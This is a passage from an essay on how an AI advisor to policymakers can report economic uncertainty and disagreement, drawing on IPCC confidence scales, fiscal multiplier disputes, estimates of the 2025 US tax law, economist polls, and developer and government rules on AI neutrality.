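*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the IPCC framework for such claims. Its co-authors include Michael Mastrandrea, the first author of the 2010 note. They argue that authors often assign confidence by expert judgement that others could not replicate, and they want systematic reviews to support the ratings instead. An earlier proposal by Miersch and Minx, *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, borrows from GRADE, a system medical researchers use to rate evidence. GRADE normally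 starts randomised trials at a high rating and observational studies at a low one, then adjusts for problems such as bias and inconsistent results. In Miersch and Minx's version, authors define the exact question, summarise the evidence in a structured way, rate its certainty and record how they did it.

Defining the question removes some disagreement. "Carbon taxes work" is too vague to rate. "A carbon tax of $50 a ton would lower a country's emissions within five years, compared with having no tax" specifies the policy, the outcome, the period and the comparison.

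Even a careful systematic review leaves room for judgement, as a dispute about carbon pricing shows. In 2024 a team that included Miersch, Lamb and Minx pooled 483 estimates from 80 studies and concluded that at least 17 of 21 carbon pricing schemes had cut emissions substantially. The team tested its results by dropping studies with weak causal designs, and separately by dropping studies with low *statistical power*, meaning a poor chance of detecting a real effect. Its main paper did not combine the two tests. *The Power of Carbon Pricing* (Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) combined them using the same estimates, and 13 schemes remained.

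They then questioned the power calculation. A study's power depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect, and the original team had assumed a 10.4 percent cut in emissions for every scheme. Piseddu and colleagues consider that far too large when the median carbon price was $12 a ton. If the true cut were half as large, the share of estimates with adequate power would fall from 34 to 14 percent. Using each scheme's own average effect instead left 91 estimates from nine schemes, eight in China and one in the United States.

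A scheme with a small effect is unlikely to pass the last filter, because small effects take much more data to detect. The nine schemes that pass therefore have strong evidence behind them, but some of the other twelve may work too. Piseddu and colleagues accept that the data are also too noisy to support the claim that carbon pricing is ineffective.

An IPCC author could defend "robust evidence" that carbon prices cut emissions under the original team's standard, but under the stricter standard "medium" would overstate the evidence outside China. Because the original team had published its bias ratings and power calculations, its critics could find which choices changed the result. An AI advisor that gives a confidence level should likewise be able to list the studies it counted and the ones it excluded.

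### Four economic claims on the scales

The table applies the IPCC's steps to four familiar claims. Another careful reader could move some of these ratings by a step.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the minimum wage to at most about 60 percent of the median wage costs few jobs | Robust | Medium | Medium |
| Rent control reduces the number of homes for rent if landlords can sell or convert them | Medium | High | High |
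| Making a central bank independent lowers average inflation | Medium | High | Medium |
| Public debt above 90 percent of GDP slows growth | Medium | Low | Low |

The evidence on the minimum wage is some of the best in economics, because American states have raised their minimums at different times and researchers can compare the results. Doruk Cengiz and colleagues studied 138 state increases and found that the number of low-wage jobs hardly changed over the following five years. David Neumark and Peter Shirley reviewed the American literature and found that most studies report some job losses. Both findings can be right if the losses are usually small, but economists still dispute which states to use for comparison. The 60 percent limit matters because Cengiz and colleagues had almost no evidence on higher minimums.

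The best study of rent control uses a 1994 vote in San Francisco that extended controls to small apartment buildings built before 1980. Rebecca Diamond and colleagues compared these with similar newer buildings. Affected landlords cut the supply of rental housing by 15 percent, mostly by selling to owner-occupiers or redeveloping, while existing tenants were more likely to stay. Theory and most other studies also suggest that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing. The size of the effect is much less certain, because rent laws differ and few cities allow such a clean comparison.

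Central bank independence gets the same ratings for evidence and agreement as rent control but deserves less confidence. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers showed in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. However, Adam Posen argued that countries with strong opposition to inflation, particularly from commercial banks, tend to have both low inflation and an independent central bank. Economists mostly agree that independence helps, partly because theory predicts it. That theory is already part of the evidence, so an advisor shouldn't count it again as agreement.

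The debt claim became famous in 2010, when Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth averaged −0.1 percent in rich countries with public debt above 90 percent of GDP. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin found a spreadsheet error and questionable choices about data and weights, and their corrected average was 2.2 percent. That is still about one percentage point lower than in countries with debt of 60 to 90 percent, but slow growth also raises the debt ratio. If output shrinks by 5 percent, a country with debt at 90 percent of GDP moves to about 95 percent without borrowing anything. The IPCC reserves low-confidence findings for matters of major concern, and the debt claim qualifies because politicians used it to argue for spending cuts.

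None of the four has a likelihood, because each describes a general tendency rather than an event with a date and place. A minister with a specific plan can ask for a probability, such as the chance that her proposed minimum wage would eliminate more than 20,000 jobs.

### When economists share data but not models

The agreement scale fails on a question like the income tax cut because "medium agreement" could mean either that most economists are half convinced the cut would raise output, or that one school is nearly sure it would and another is nearly sure it wouldn't. A minister should act differently in the two cases, since more research of the usual kind may help in the first and do little in the second.

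Likelihoods have the same problem. Suppose Keynesians put the chance that the cut raises output this year at 90 percent and new classical economists put it at 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, or "about as likely as not", a view neither school holds.

More data may not bring them together. By Bayes' rule, someone choosing between models A and B should update their odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the data if A is right ÷ chance of the data if B is right)

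Suppose households save most of a tax cut. New classical economists say the households expected higher taxes later, while Keynesians say they were paying off debts after a recession. If both models made that saving equally probable, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and nobody should change their odds on which model is right. A hundred more studies with the same result would raise the evidence rating to "robust" but wouldn't help the minister choose between the models. One expert in Kause and colleagues' survey asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

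Mastrandrea and colleagues partly anticipated the problem. They warn that experts underestimate the uncertainty that comes from competing frameworks, and they ask authors to decide early where they need to describe a range of views. Their rule about rating each link separately is the most useful to an AI advisor, because the advisor can treat the model as the first link. The advisor can write: "If households spend most of the money, the cut would very likely (90–100%) raise output this year. If they save it because they expect higher taxes later, the chance is about 10%. Economists disagree about which is closer to the truth, and the existing data fit both."

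## Reporting disagreement between models and schools of economics

A minister who hears only that "economists disagree" about her tax cut learns little, because she can't tell whether new figures or a better study might settle the matter, or only her own choice of goals. An AI advisor should therefore find out what the economists disagree about before reporting the disagreement.

Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, sort disagreements among central bankers into three kinds. Policymakers may disagree about which shocks have hit the economy, how the economy responds to them, or which outcomes are worse. For a minister, it helps to split the second kind into disagreements about the size of an effect and disagreements about the structure of the economy.

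| They disagree about | How the advisor can tell | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | They agree once they use the same figures | Better or newer statistics |
| The size of an effect | They accept the same model but put different numbers in it | More or better studies |
| The structure of the economy | Each rejects the other's model, whatever numbers go in it | Evidence that the two models predict differently |
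| Values | They would choose differently even with the same forecast | The minister's own policy weights |

### What lies behind a fiscal multiplier

The *fiscal multiplier* is the extra output from each dollar of government spending or tax cuts. In January 2009 Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, who were advising President-elect Obama, used a multiplier of about 1.6 for government purchases. John Cogan, John Taylor and colleagues soon ran similar spending through a newer model and got multipliers below 1. Romer and Bernstein had assumed that the Federal Reserve would keep interest rates near zero throughout. In the newer model the Fed eventually raised rates, and households spent less because they expected higher taxes.

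Each school makes its own assumptions about these things.

| School | Central bank's response | Slack (idle workers and machines) | Expectations | Typical multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keynesian | Does little to offset the spending | Plenty in a slump | Households spend according to current income | Above 1 in a slump |
| New Keynesian | Raises rates, unless they are stuck near zero | Some, because prices adjust slowly | Households plan ahead, though some can't borrow | Below 1 normally, above 1 near zero rates |
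| New classical | Has little lasting effect on output | Little or none | Households expect to pay for the spending in later taxes | Between 0 and 1 |

In its account of how it modelled the 2025 US tax and spending law, CBO (2026) gives a central estimate that each extra dollar of demand adds $1.15 of output over four quarters, with a low estimate of $0.38 and a high one of $1.90. Over eight quarters the central estimate falls to $0.50, because output in the second year is lower than it would have been without the extra demand. Two economists who agree completely could therefore cite $1.15 and $0.50. The advisor should check that two figures cover the same period before looking for a deeper dispute.

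For a tax cut, the result also depends on how much of the money people spend. CBO assumes that households unable to borrow or save spend all of it within the year, while other households spend two cents of each extra dollar of lifetime income. If 30 percent of a one-off tax cut goes to constrained households, people spend about 31 cents of each dollar, and output rises by 36 cents (0.31 × 1.15). If 60 percent goes to them, output rises by 70 cents. Economists who disagree about that share are disputing the size of the effect, but a new classical economist rejects the calculation, arguing that households that expect higher taxes later would save the whole tax cut.

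A deep slump strengthens the Keynesian case for a tax cut but weakens the argument that the cut will raise output by encouraging work. CBO expects that when unemployment is high, most people drawn into the labour force by lower taxes will either fail to find jobs or take jobs that others would have had. At full employment, the extra workers add fully to output.

### What an average hides

Suppose three models give multipliers of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and the advisor gives them weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If model k has weight wₖ, multiplier mₖ and error σₖ, then

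mean = Σ wₖmₖ

variance = Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(mₖ − mean)²

The mean is 1.0. The second part of the variance, which measures how far apart the models are, is 0.25 × 0.5² + 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.125. Its square root, about 0.35, is the spread between models. If each model also has an error of 0.3, the first part is 0.3² = 0.09, and the total error is √(0.09 + 0.125) = √0.215, or about 0.46.

An advisor that reports only "1.0, give or take 0.46" gets the arithmetic right but doesn't show the minister that 58 percent of the variance comes from disagreement between models.

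The mean also doesn't show how opinion is divided. If nobody supported the middle model and the other two had weights of 0.5 each, the mean would still be 1.0. But the chance that the true multiplier lies between 0.9 and 1.1 would fall from about 16 percent to 7 percent, assuming normally distributed errors.

Sometimes the models differ only because they assume different conditions. If the estimate of 1.5 applies when the central bank holds its interest rate and the estimate of 0.5 applies when the bank raises it, the minister needs a forecast of what the bank is likely to do, not an average of the two estimates.

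The weights are another weakness. *Bayesian model averaging* weights each model in proportion to its initial plausibility multiplied by how well it predicted past data, so models that predicted the data equally well keep their initial relative weights.

### Choosing a policy without one agreed model

Suppose output is 100 billion below what the economy could produce, and the minister wants to close the gap with extra spending. The table shows how far output would end up from the target. The advisor squares each of these distances, as in the central bank's loss function.

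| Extra spending | Multiplier 0.5 | Multiplier 1.0 | Multiplier 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 billion | −67 | −33 | 0 |
| 82 billion | −59 | −18 | +23 |
| 100 billion | −50 | 0 | +50 |
| 200 billion | 0 | +100 | +200 |

William Brock, Steven Durlauf and Kenneth West proposed reporting results in roughly this way in the 2000s. They wanted policymakers to see how both the outcome of a given policy and the best policy vary across models. Here the best amount is 67, 100 or 200 billion, depending on the model. A list like this can mislead if it gives a discredited model the same space as a good one. It also becomes unreadable with many models, and Adrian and colleagues mention a public archive of more than 150 models.

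In 1967 William Brainard showed why doubt about a policy's effect can justify doing less of it. If the gap is G, the mean multiplier is μ and its error is σ, the expected squared miss from spending x is (G − μx)² + σ²x². It is smallest when

x = μG ÷ (μ² + σ²)

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.46, the minister should spend about 82 billion. If the advisor counted only the error of 0.3 inside each model, it would recommend 92 billion. Averaging the best amounts from the three models would give 117 billion, more than either. Adrian and colleagues similarly warn that the best interest-rate path is not a weighted average of the best paths for each scenario.

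Following Brainard's argument can be a mistake when inaction is also risky. Ulf Söderström later showed that a central bank may need to respond more strongly when it is unsure how persistent inflation is, because inflation could otherwise drift far from target.

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed *robust control* for economics. The policymaker starts with one model, considers others close enough to it that they can't easily be ruled out with the data, and picks the policy with the least bad worst case. For the three multipliers here, that policy is to spend 100 billion, which misses the target by at most 50 billion. This is more than Brainard's 82 billion, which risks a shortfall of 59 billion. But the choice depends heavily on which models are included. Adding a model with a multiplier of 0.1 raises it to 125 billion, even if hardly anyone believes that model.

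A policymaker who can act repeatedly may do better with a rule that works tolerably in every model. In 1999 Andrew Levin, Volker Wieland and John Williams tested interest rate rules in four models of the US economy. Simple rules that moved the rate gradually did nearly as well as complicated ones, while complicated rules tuned to one model were less reliable in the others. A minister could similarly spend, each year, an amount equal to the remaining gap between output and its target, and cut spending if output overshoots. If the gap starts at 100 billion and the effects of spending last, output will miss the target by 12.5 billion after three years with a multiplier of 0.5 or 1.5, and by nothing with a multiplier of 1.0. With CBO's high estimate of 1.90, output would still be 73 billion above target, and with a multiplier above 2 the misses would grow every year. Such rules fail when all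 the tested models share the same mistake. The four models in the 1999 study all assumed that people forecast rationally, and very gradual rules can destabilise an economy in which people just extrapolate from the past.

An advisor can show a minister several of these answers in a few lines. If the recommended spending is between 80 and 100 billion in all of them, the choice of method hardly matters. If they differ widely, she should know which assumption causes the difference.

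### Weighting scenarios instead of models

The method in the 2026 Federal Reserve paper, whose authors include the Duke University statistician Mike West, connects scenarios with probabilities. Adrian and colleagues turn each scenario j into a full range of outcomes, pⱼ(y), and combine them:

f(y) = Σ αⱼpⱼ(y)

They choose the weights, αⱼ, so that the combination comes as close as possible to a *reference distribution*, a separate forecast of the probability of every outcome. This forecast could come from a survey or a statistical model. They call the method Scenario Synthesis.

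A high weight means that a scenario helps reproduce the reference distribution better than the other listed scenarios do. The weights usually aren't probabilities, although they look like them. They are probabilities only if all the scenarios and the reference distribution come from one model, and the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping.

Adrian and colleagues tested the method on the Fed staff's scenarios from December 2007, just before the worst of the financial crisis. One scenario was a credit crunch.

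| Reference distribution | Chance that output would shrink in 2008 | Weight on the credit crunch |
|---|---|---|
| New York Fed staff | 25% | 0.24 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 7% | 0.01 |

The same scenario was important or negligible depending on whose probabilities the method had to match. The 0.24 is also easy to misread. Adrian and colleagues cap each scenario's weight at that of the staff's main forecast, and with the New York Fed's probabilities, the main forecast, the credit crunch and two optimistic scenarios all received 0.238. A reader who took these weights as odds would conclude that a crunch was no more likely than unusually fast growth.

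The method is more useful for finding gaps. No combination of the 2007 scenarios came close to the New York Fed's distribution, because even the credit crunch scenario was too mild. An AI advisor could run the same check on the schools' forecasts. If no combination of them allows for a risk that investors or forecasters take seriously, an explanation is missing from the list. When reasonable reference distributions differ, Adrian and colleagues report the weights under each one, and the advisor should too.

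*Decision Synthesis in Monetary Policy* (Chernis, Koop and colleagues, 2024) combines models according to decision goals as well as forecasts. This may suit a committee with an agreed target, but it would be risky for an advisor to a minister, because the minister's dislike of unemployment could change how credible a model appears.

### Why estimates of the 2025 tax law differ

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 extended most of the 2017 tax cuts, added new ones and cut some spending. Eight groups estimated its effects while Congress was debating it. The table's figures come from CRFB's *CEA’s Fantastical Economic Assumptions*, except for the Tax Foundation's. Those come from CRFB's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO*, so that every row but the first refers to the House version. Costs are for 2025–34, in trillions of dollars.

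| Modeller | Covers | Cost before economic effects | Cost after | Output in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Council of Economic Advisers (Senate version) | Taxes | 4.2 | 2.0 | +2.4 to 2.7% |
| Tax Foundation | Taxes | 4.0 | 3.1 | +0.8% (long run) |
| American Enterprise Institute | Whole bill | 2.4 | 2.1 | +0.4% (2035) |
| Tax Policy Center | Taxes | 3.8 | 3.6 | +0.4% |
| CBO | Whole bill | 3.0 | 3.4 | +0.4% |
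| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Whole bill | 2.8 | 3.2 | +0.4% |
| Joint Committee on Taxation | Taxes | 3.8 | 3.7 | +0.2% (2030–34) |
| Yale Budget Lab | Whole bill | 2.7 | 3.5 | −0.1% |

Much of the variation comes from differences in what is being estimated, not from disagreement. The Joint Committee, which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, left out the spending cuts that CBO included, so its cost before economic effects is higher. Estimates also differ by version of the bill. According to McBride's *Will the Big Beautiful Bill Lead to an Economic Boom*, the Tax Foundation expected a long-run gain of 0.8 percent from the House bill and 1.2 percent from the Senate's, mainly because the Senate permanently let businesses deduct the full cost of equipment immediately.

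Models also differ because they make different assumptions about what people expected. The Joint Committee averaged three models to get a rise in output of 0.4 percent over the decade. One of them gave about 0.7 percent. It assumed people had expected the 2017 tax cuts to expire, so the extension surprised them and they worked more. The other two assumed people had partly expected the extension. If the committee weighted the models equally, those two averaged only about 0.25 percent. A minister would learn more from being told that the estimates depend on whether people already expected the extension than from the 0.4 percent average.

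The deepest dispute is over *crowding out*, in which government borrowing raises interest rates and so reduces private investment. McBride, the Tax Foundation's chief economist, acknowledges that its model, unlike the Joint Committee's, leaves this out. In CBO's method, each extra percentage point of debt relative to GDP eventually raises the ten-year interest rate by almost 0.02 percentage points. CBO expected the House bill to raise debt relative to GDP by about 7 points, which implies an interest rate nearly 0.14 points higher and roughly 0.6 percent less private investment each year.

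Higher interest rates also make the government's debt more expensive. CBO expected economic growth to recover $124 billion of the House bill's cost, but it also expected higher rates to add $441 billion in interest payments. All five estimates in which economic effects reduce the cost leave out the added interest from higher rates.

The White House figures are far higher than the others, and the gap widens by 2028. The Council expected output to be 4.6 to 4.9 percent higher by then, compared with 0.1 to 1.3 percent in the other estimates. McBride traces about half of the Council's short-run gain to a surge in consumer spending. He says the Council overlooked tax increases that shrink the individual tax cuts by about 10 percent, and spending cuts that shrink the stimulus by another 20 percent. Correcting both would lower the 2028 figure by only about 0.7 points, so most of the gap must come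 from how strongly the Council expects people and firms to respond. Neither critic is neutral, since the Tax Foundation has a rival estimate and CRFB campaigns for lower deficits, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026) defends its optimistic estimates by showing that output grew faster after the 2017 tax cuts than CBO and the Fed had forecast. This is weak evidence about the effect of the tax cuts, because the gap between a forecast and the outcome reflects everything the forecasters did not anticipate. Congress also raised limits on federal spending in 2018.

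Estimates of the final law's effects still differ. In its February outlook, CBO (2026) estimated that the law would add $4.7 trillion to deficits over 2026–2035, including economic effects and interest. CRFB's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion* reports that CBO expects output to be 0.7 percent higher on average over the decade. Penn Wharton expected output to fall by 0.3 percent over ten years and 4.6 percent after thirty, according to NTD's *White House Projects Economic Growth With One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. Penn Wharton attributes the long-run fall to workers having less equipment and other capital, so crowding out is probably again the main reason the estimates differ.

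### Counting economists without misleading the reader

An advisor that says "estimates of the bill's effect on output range from −0.1 to 2.7 percent" makes the estimates sound evenly spread. Seven of the eight lie between −0.1 and 0.8 percent, and the White House figure is 2.7. The minister should know this, even though the seven estimates aren't independent evidence, since the modellers read the same research and use much of the same data.

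An advisor can use polls by the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school to see how economists are divided on many questions. The Center sends a short statement to several dozen prominent economists. Each chooses an answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle, or gives no opinion. They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. The Center publishes every answer with the economist's name, and shows the totals unweighted and weighted by confidence. Researchers also use the panel to check AI models' answers.

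Weighting economists' votes by their confidence can reverse the result. If six economists agree with a claim, each with a confidence of 5, and four disagree, each with a confidence of 9, the unweighted vote is 60 to 40 in favour, but the weighted vote is 55 to 45 against. Confidence may reflect expertise or just temperament, so the advisor should give the unweighted vote first.

In November 2017, the Center asked economists whether the tax bills then in Congress would leave US debt substantially higher a decade later. Of the 38 who answered, 37 agreed, and the other later said he had misread the question. A chatbot that wrote "some economists expect higher debt, while others disagree" would have described a disagreement that didn't exist among these economists.

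In 2013 the Center asked the panel whether raising the federal minimum wage to $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. 34 percent agreed, 32 percent disagreed and 24 percent were uncertain, so "economists are divided" is accurate on this question. But when the Center asked whether the increase would be desirable policy, 47 percent agreed and only 11 percent disagreed. Some panellists apparently thought that higher pay was worth the risk to jobs, so an advisor that reported only the second vote would be mixing estimates with values.

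Giving a small minority the same space as a large majority is called *false balance*, and reporting the numbers doesn't fully correct the impression it creates. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how the Chicago panel had voted on several questions. Participants who also read one comment from each side saw less difference between the lopsided questions and the split ones than participants who saw only the votes. An advisor should therefore avoid pairing quotations on a lopsided question. It can instead state the vote, explain the majority's reasoning and give the minority's best argument in a sentence.

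The panel is limited because its members mostly work at a few leading universities and can interpret words like "substantially" differently. Its vote shows what economists think, but is only indirect evidence about the economy, since a large majority can be wrong.

### When the answer depends on the analyst

Economists can disagree even when they study the same question with the same data. In *many-analyst studies*, researchers give one dataset to many teams and compare the results. In the best-known early example, published in 2018, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't.

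In 2021, Nick Huntington-Klein and colleagues had up to seven researchers independently repeat each of two published economics studies, starting from the raw data. No two ended up with the same sample size, because they cleaned the data differently. The spread of their estimates was three to four times the typical standard error they reported, but a reader with only one researcher's results would have seen just the standard error.

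Some of these choices might follow from the researchers' politics. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. Their 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

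| Teams' view of immigration | Significantly negative estimates | Significantly positive estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Against | 11.9% | 3.7% |
| In favour | 2.8% | 5.9% |

Borjas and Breznau found that, after adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, moving from an anti-immigration team to a pro-immigration one was like moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of estimates. Five choices accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. For example, teams had to decide which countries to include and whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving each year. Other participants, who scored the methods without knowing whose they were, rated the moderate teams' methods highest.

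The finding is fragile. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, and the average estimates of the two camps barely differ before the adjustments. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but argued that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. Including them made the effect statistically insignificant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that each of these teams was the only one in its category of disciplines. The adjustment compares teams within a category, so a team with no others in its category contributes nothing to the estimated effect of ideology. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions of the analysis, and 81 showed no significant effect.

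In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the claim of a coding error false and stand by their conclusions. They had run 883 versions of their own and found an effect in 88 percent of them, though by a looser standard of significance. Both sides tested their result many times and reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about which versions were reasonable. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that researchers' choices drive results, but weak evidence that politics does.

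An AI advisor that analyses data once is like a single team in the immigration experiment. Between them, the teams used 58 combinations of the five decisions. An advisor could run all 58 and tell the minister how many show a negative effect. It should decide which combinations are defensible before it sees the results, and publish the list so that others can challenge it.

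## Whether the advisor should recommend a policy

The minister can still ask, "So should I do it?" after an AI advisor has given her a range, run every defensible version of the analysis and explained why economists disagree. People who study expert advice have defended at least four ways of answering her.

### Four views of the expert's job

On the most restrained view, the advisor reports the evidence without recommending a policy. CBO, for example, never says whether Congress should pass a bill. One argument for this restraint is that voters can't remove a chatbot whose choices they dislike, as they can a minister. Restraint also keeps the evidence useful to both sides, since a party that opposes a tax cut has reason to distrust the multiplier estimated by an advisor that endorses it. The case for restraint is stronger for AI than for human economists, because one developer's opinions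 could sway every government that consults its model.

If the minister asks only whether a £10 billion tax cut would raise output, an advisor that sticks to her question won't tell her what else the money could be used for. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke compares experts to people helping a visitor find somewhere to eat. An advocate names a restaurant, while an *honest broker* hands over a guide to all the restaurants in town. A broker advising on the tax cut would also set out the likely effects of a larger tax-free allowance, a one-off payment to households, lower payroll taxes and less borrowing. Pielke thinks brokers matter most when people disagree about values and the evidence is uncertain, as in most arguments about tax. He also thinks a committee with varied opinions usually does the job better than one person, and an AI advisor is closer to one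 person, even though it can write a long list of options in seconds.

Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on limiting climate change, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch argue in a 2015 article that people can't choose goals sensibly until they see what reaching them involves. They say experts should therefore map several pathways, including side effects, and take them back to the decision makers, who may then change their goals. A minister who wants to balance the budget in three years might learn that this means closing hospitals, and decide to take six years instead. An AI advisor could repeat this process ten times in an afternoon. But an advisor that helps to revise goals can also steer them. Edenhofer and Kowarsch had in mind public assessments with many participants, who would probably notice the steering, whereas nobody else is present when a minister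 talks to a chatbot.

The advisor can instead say which policy it thinks best. Pielke objects to "stealth" advocates, who present a preference as though it followed from the science, but not to experts who recommend a policy openly. An open recommendation gives the minister something to argue with. It also helps with the hardest step, weighing the policy's effects against each other, which she may be badly placed to do herself. A tax cut affects output, working hours, debt and interest rates, often in opposite directions, and an advisor that hands over a dozen estimates without a conclusion leaves the weighing to the person with the least training in it.

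That last argument is a good reason for the advisor to do the adding up, but not for it to pick the weights. In a conditional recommendation of the kind Myrdal wanted, the advisor does the adding up and the minister chooses the weights, so this should be the default on contested questions.

### The limits of conditional recommendations

In the earlier interest rate example, the advice was to hold if the weight on unemployment exceeded about 1.17 and to raise otherwise. A client who doesn't know her weight can't use that advice. If the advisor asks for it, her answer may depend on the wording of the question. Her past decisions are often a better guide. A minister who turned down a scheme costing £60,000 per job and funded one costing £40,000 apparently values a job at between the two, and the advisor can ask whether she still does. Some politicians will also refuse to name a weight, because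 an opponent could quote it.

The number of cases also grows quickly as conditions are added. Three yes-or-no conditions produce eight cases and five produce 32, which is too many for most readers. Suppose the case for a tax cut depends on whether households spend the money, whether the central bank raises rates in response, and whether the minister cares more about growth or debt. If the cut is a bad idea in all four cases where the bank raises rates, one sentence can cover them. If the other four depend only on whether growth matters more than debt, the advisor can leave out household spending. The advisor can then tell the minister, "The tax cut makes sense only if you expect the central bank not to offset it and you care more about growth than debt."

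Anyone who lists options has already selected among them, and the selection affects the choice. In experiments published in 1989, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson found that people are more likely to choose a product when it is in the middle of the range on offer. If policymakers behave similarly, an interest rate of 4 percent looks moderate in a list of 3.75, 4 and 4.25, and aggressive in a list of 3.5, 3.75 and 4. This could happen even if the advisor describes every option accurately. The advisor can include "no change" every time, say how it chose the other options and ask what is missing. This won't make the list neutral, but the client can see how it was made.

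### What developers and the US government require

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document revised on 29 October 2026, sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the aim as good judgement in situations that instructions don't cover, while "remaining faithful to human intent". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but models shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what someone wants to hear.

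Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". The model should instead raise overlooked consequences and help the person reflect, without treating its prediction of her eventual decision as her actual decision. For the minister's tax cut, this is close to what Edenhofer and Kowarsch recommend. The minister can also ask for the best case for the cut and get it.

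It is less clear what an objective answer to "Which would you choose?" would be, because choosing requires weighing competing goals, and being objective doesn't settle how much weight each should get. The permission for developers could also let a government deploy an advisor with instructions to favour its own programme, and the civil servants using it might never see those instructions. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Nearly all contested economic questions are difficult. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

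Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document it calls a constitution, published in January 2026. The constitution compares Claude to judges, mediators and civil servants, who serve people of all political views and keep quiet about their own. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This reticence is mainly for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

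This fits economics fairly well, though the advisor should give a conditional recommendation when values differ and a range when the evidence is ambiguous. Somebody also has to judge when the evidence is clear. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Anthropic described its aim as treating competing viewpoints with "equal depth". Equal depth suits the minimum wage's effect on jobs, on which the Chicago panel's vote was split. It would create false balance on the 2017 tax bills, where the panel's vote was nearly unanimous, so the constitution's exception for clear evidence should apply there.

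The constitution also lets Claude decline to give its opinion while admitting that it has one. That may be fine in a conversation about abortion, but it is awkward when Claude is advising a minister. She would know that Claude has a preference, and that it might affect which options Claude lists for her, but she would not know what the preference is.

The US government writes its requirements into contracts. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's December guidance on applying the order, sets out two principles for the language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological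 neutrality", developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

The duty to acknowledge uncertainty counts against answering a question about a tax cut with only "0.63 percent". The exception to the neutrality rule allows a conditional recommendation. If an official says she values a dollar for a poor household as much as two dollars for a rich one, she has prompted that judgement, so the model may use it. A default weight also seems acceptable, as long as she can easily find it.

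The memo doesn't settle whether a distributional weight is an ideological judgement. The Biden administration allowed such weights, the Trump administration withdrew them, and each presumably thought its own method was neutral. An AI advisor can avoid the argument by showing the result with and without the weights.

Agencies also have to give their staff a way to report answers that violate the principles, and a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. But Vought sets no test or pass mark for neutrality. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for a vendor's own bias tests and its instructions for how a model should respond when information is contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". The memo doesn't bind national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies have been writing it into their own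 purchasing rules, as the Department of Energy (2026) did in May.

### One question from three clients

An AI advisor should answer a central banker differently from a student, but none of these documents distinguishes much between them. Suppose three people ask the advisor, "Should interest rates go up?" Under the estimates used earlier, holding rates would leave inflation one point above target, and raising them would halve that excess but push unemployment 0.8 points too high.

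A central banker's legal mandate settles some of the value judgments. British law puts price stability first and support for growth and employment second, so the advisor can rule out weighting unemployment so heavily that inflation would never return to target. The US Congress gave the Federal Reserve the goals of maximum employment and stable prices without ranking them, so the advisor can rule out less there. The advisor could tell a member of the Bank of England's committee, "I recommend raising rates unless you think one point of excess unemployment is worse than about 1.1 points of excess inflation. Your remit allows either view, as long as inflation gets back to 2 percent." The advisor should not cite the coming election or the government's interest bill as reasons to hold rates, because neither is part of the committee's mandate.

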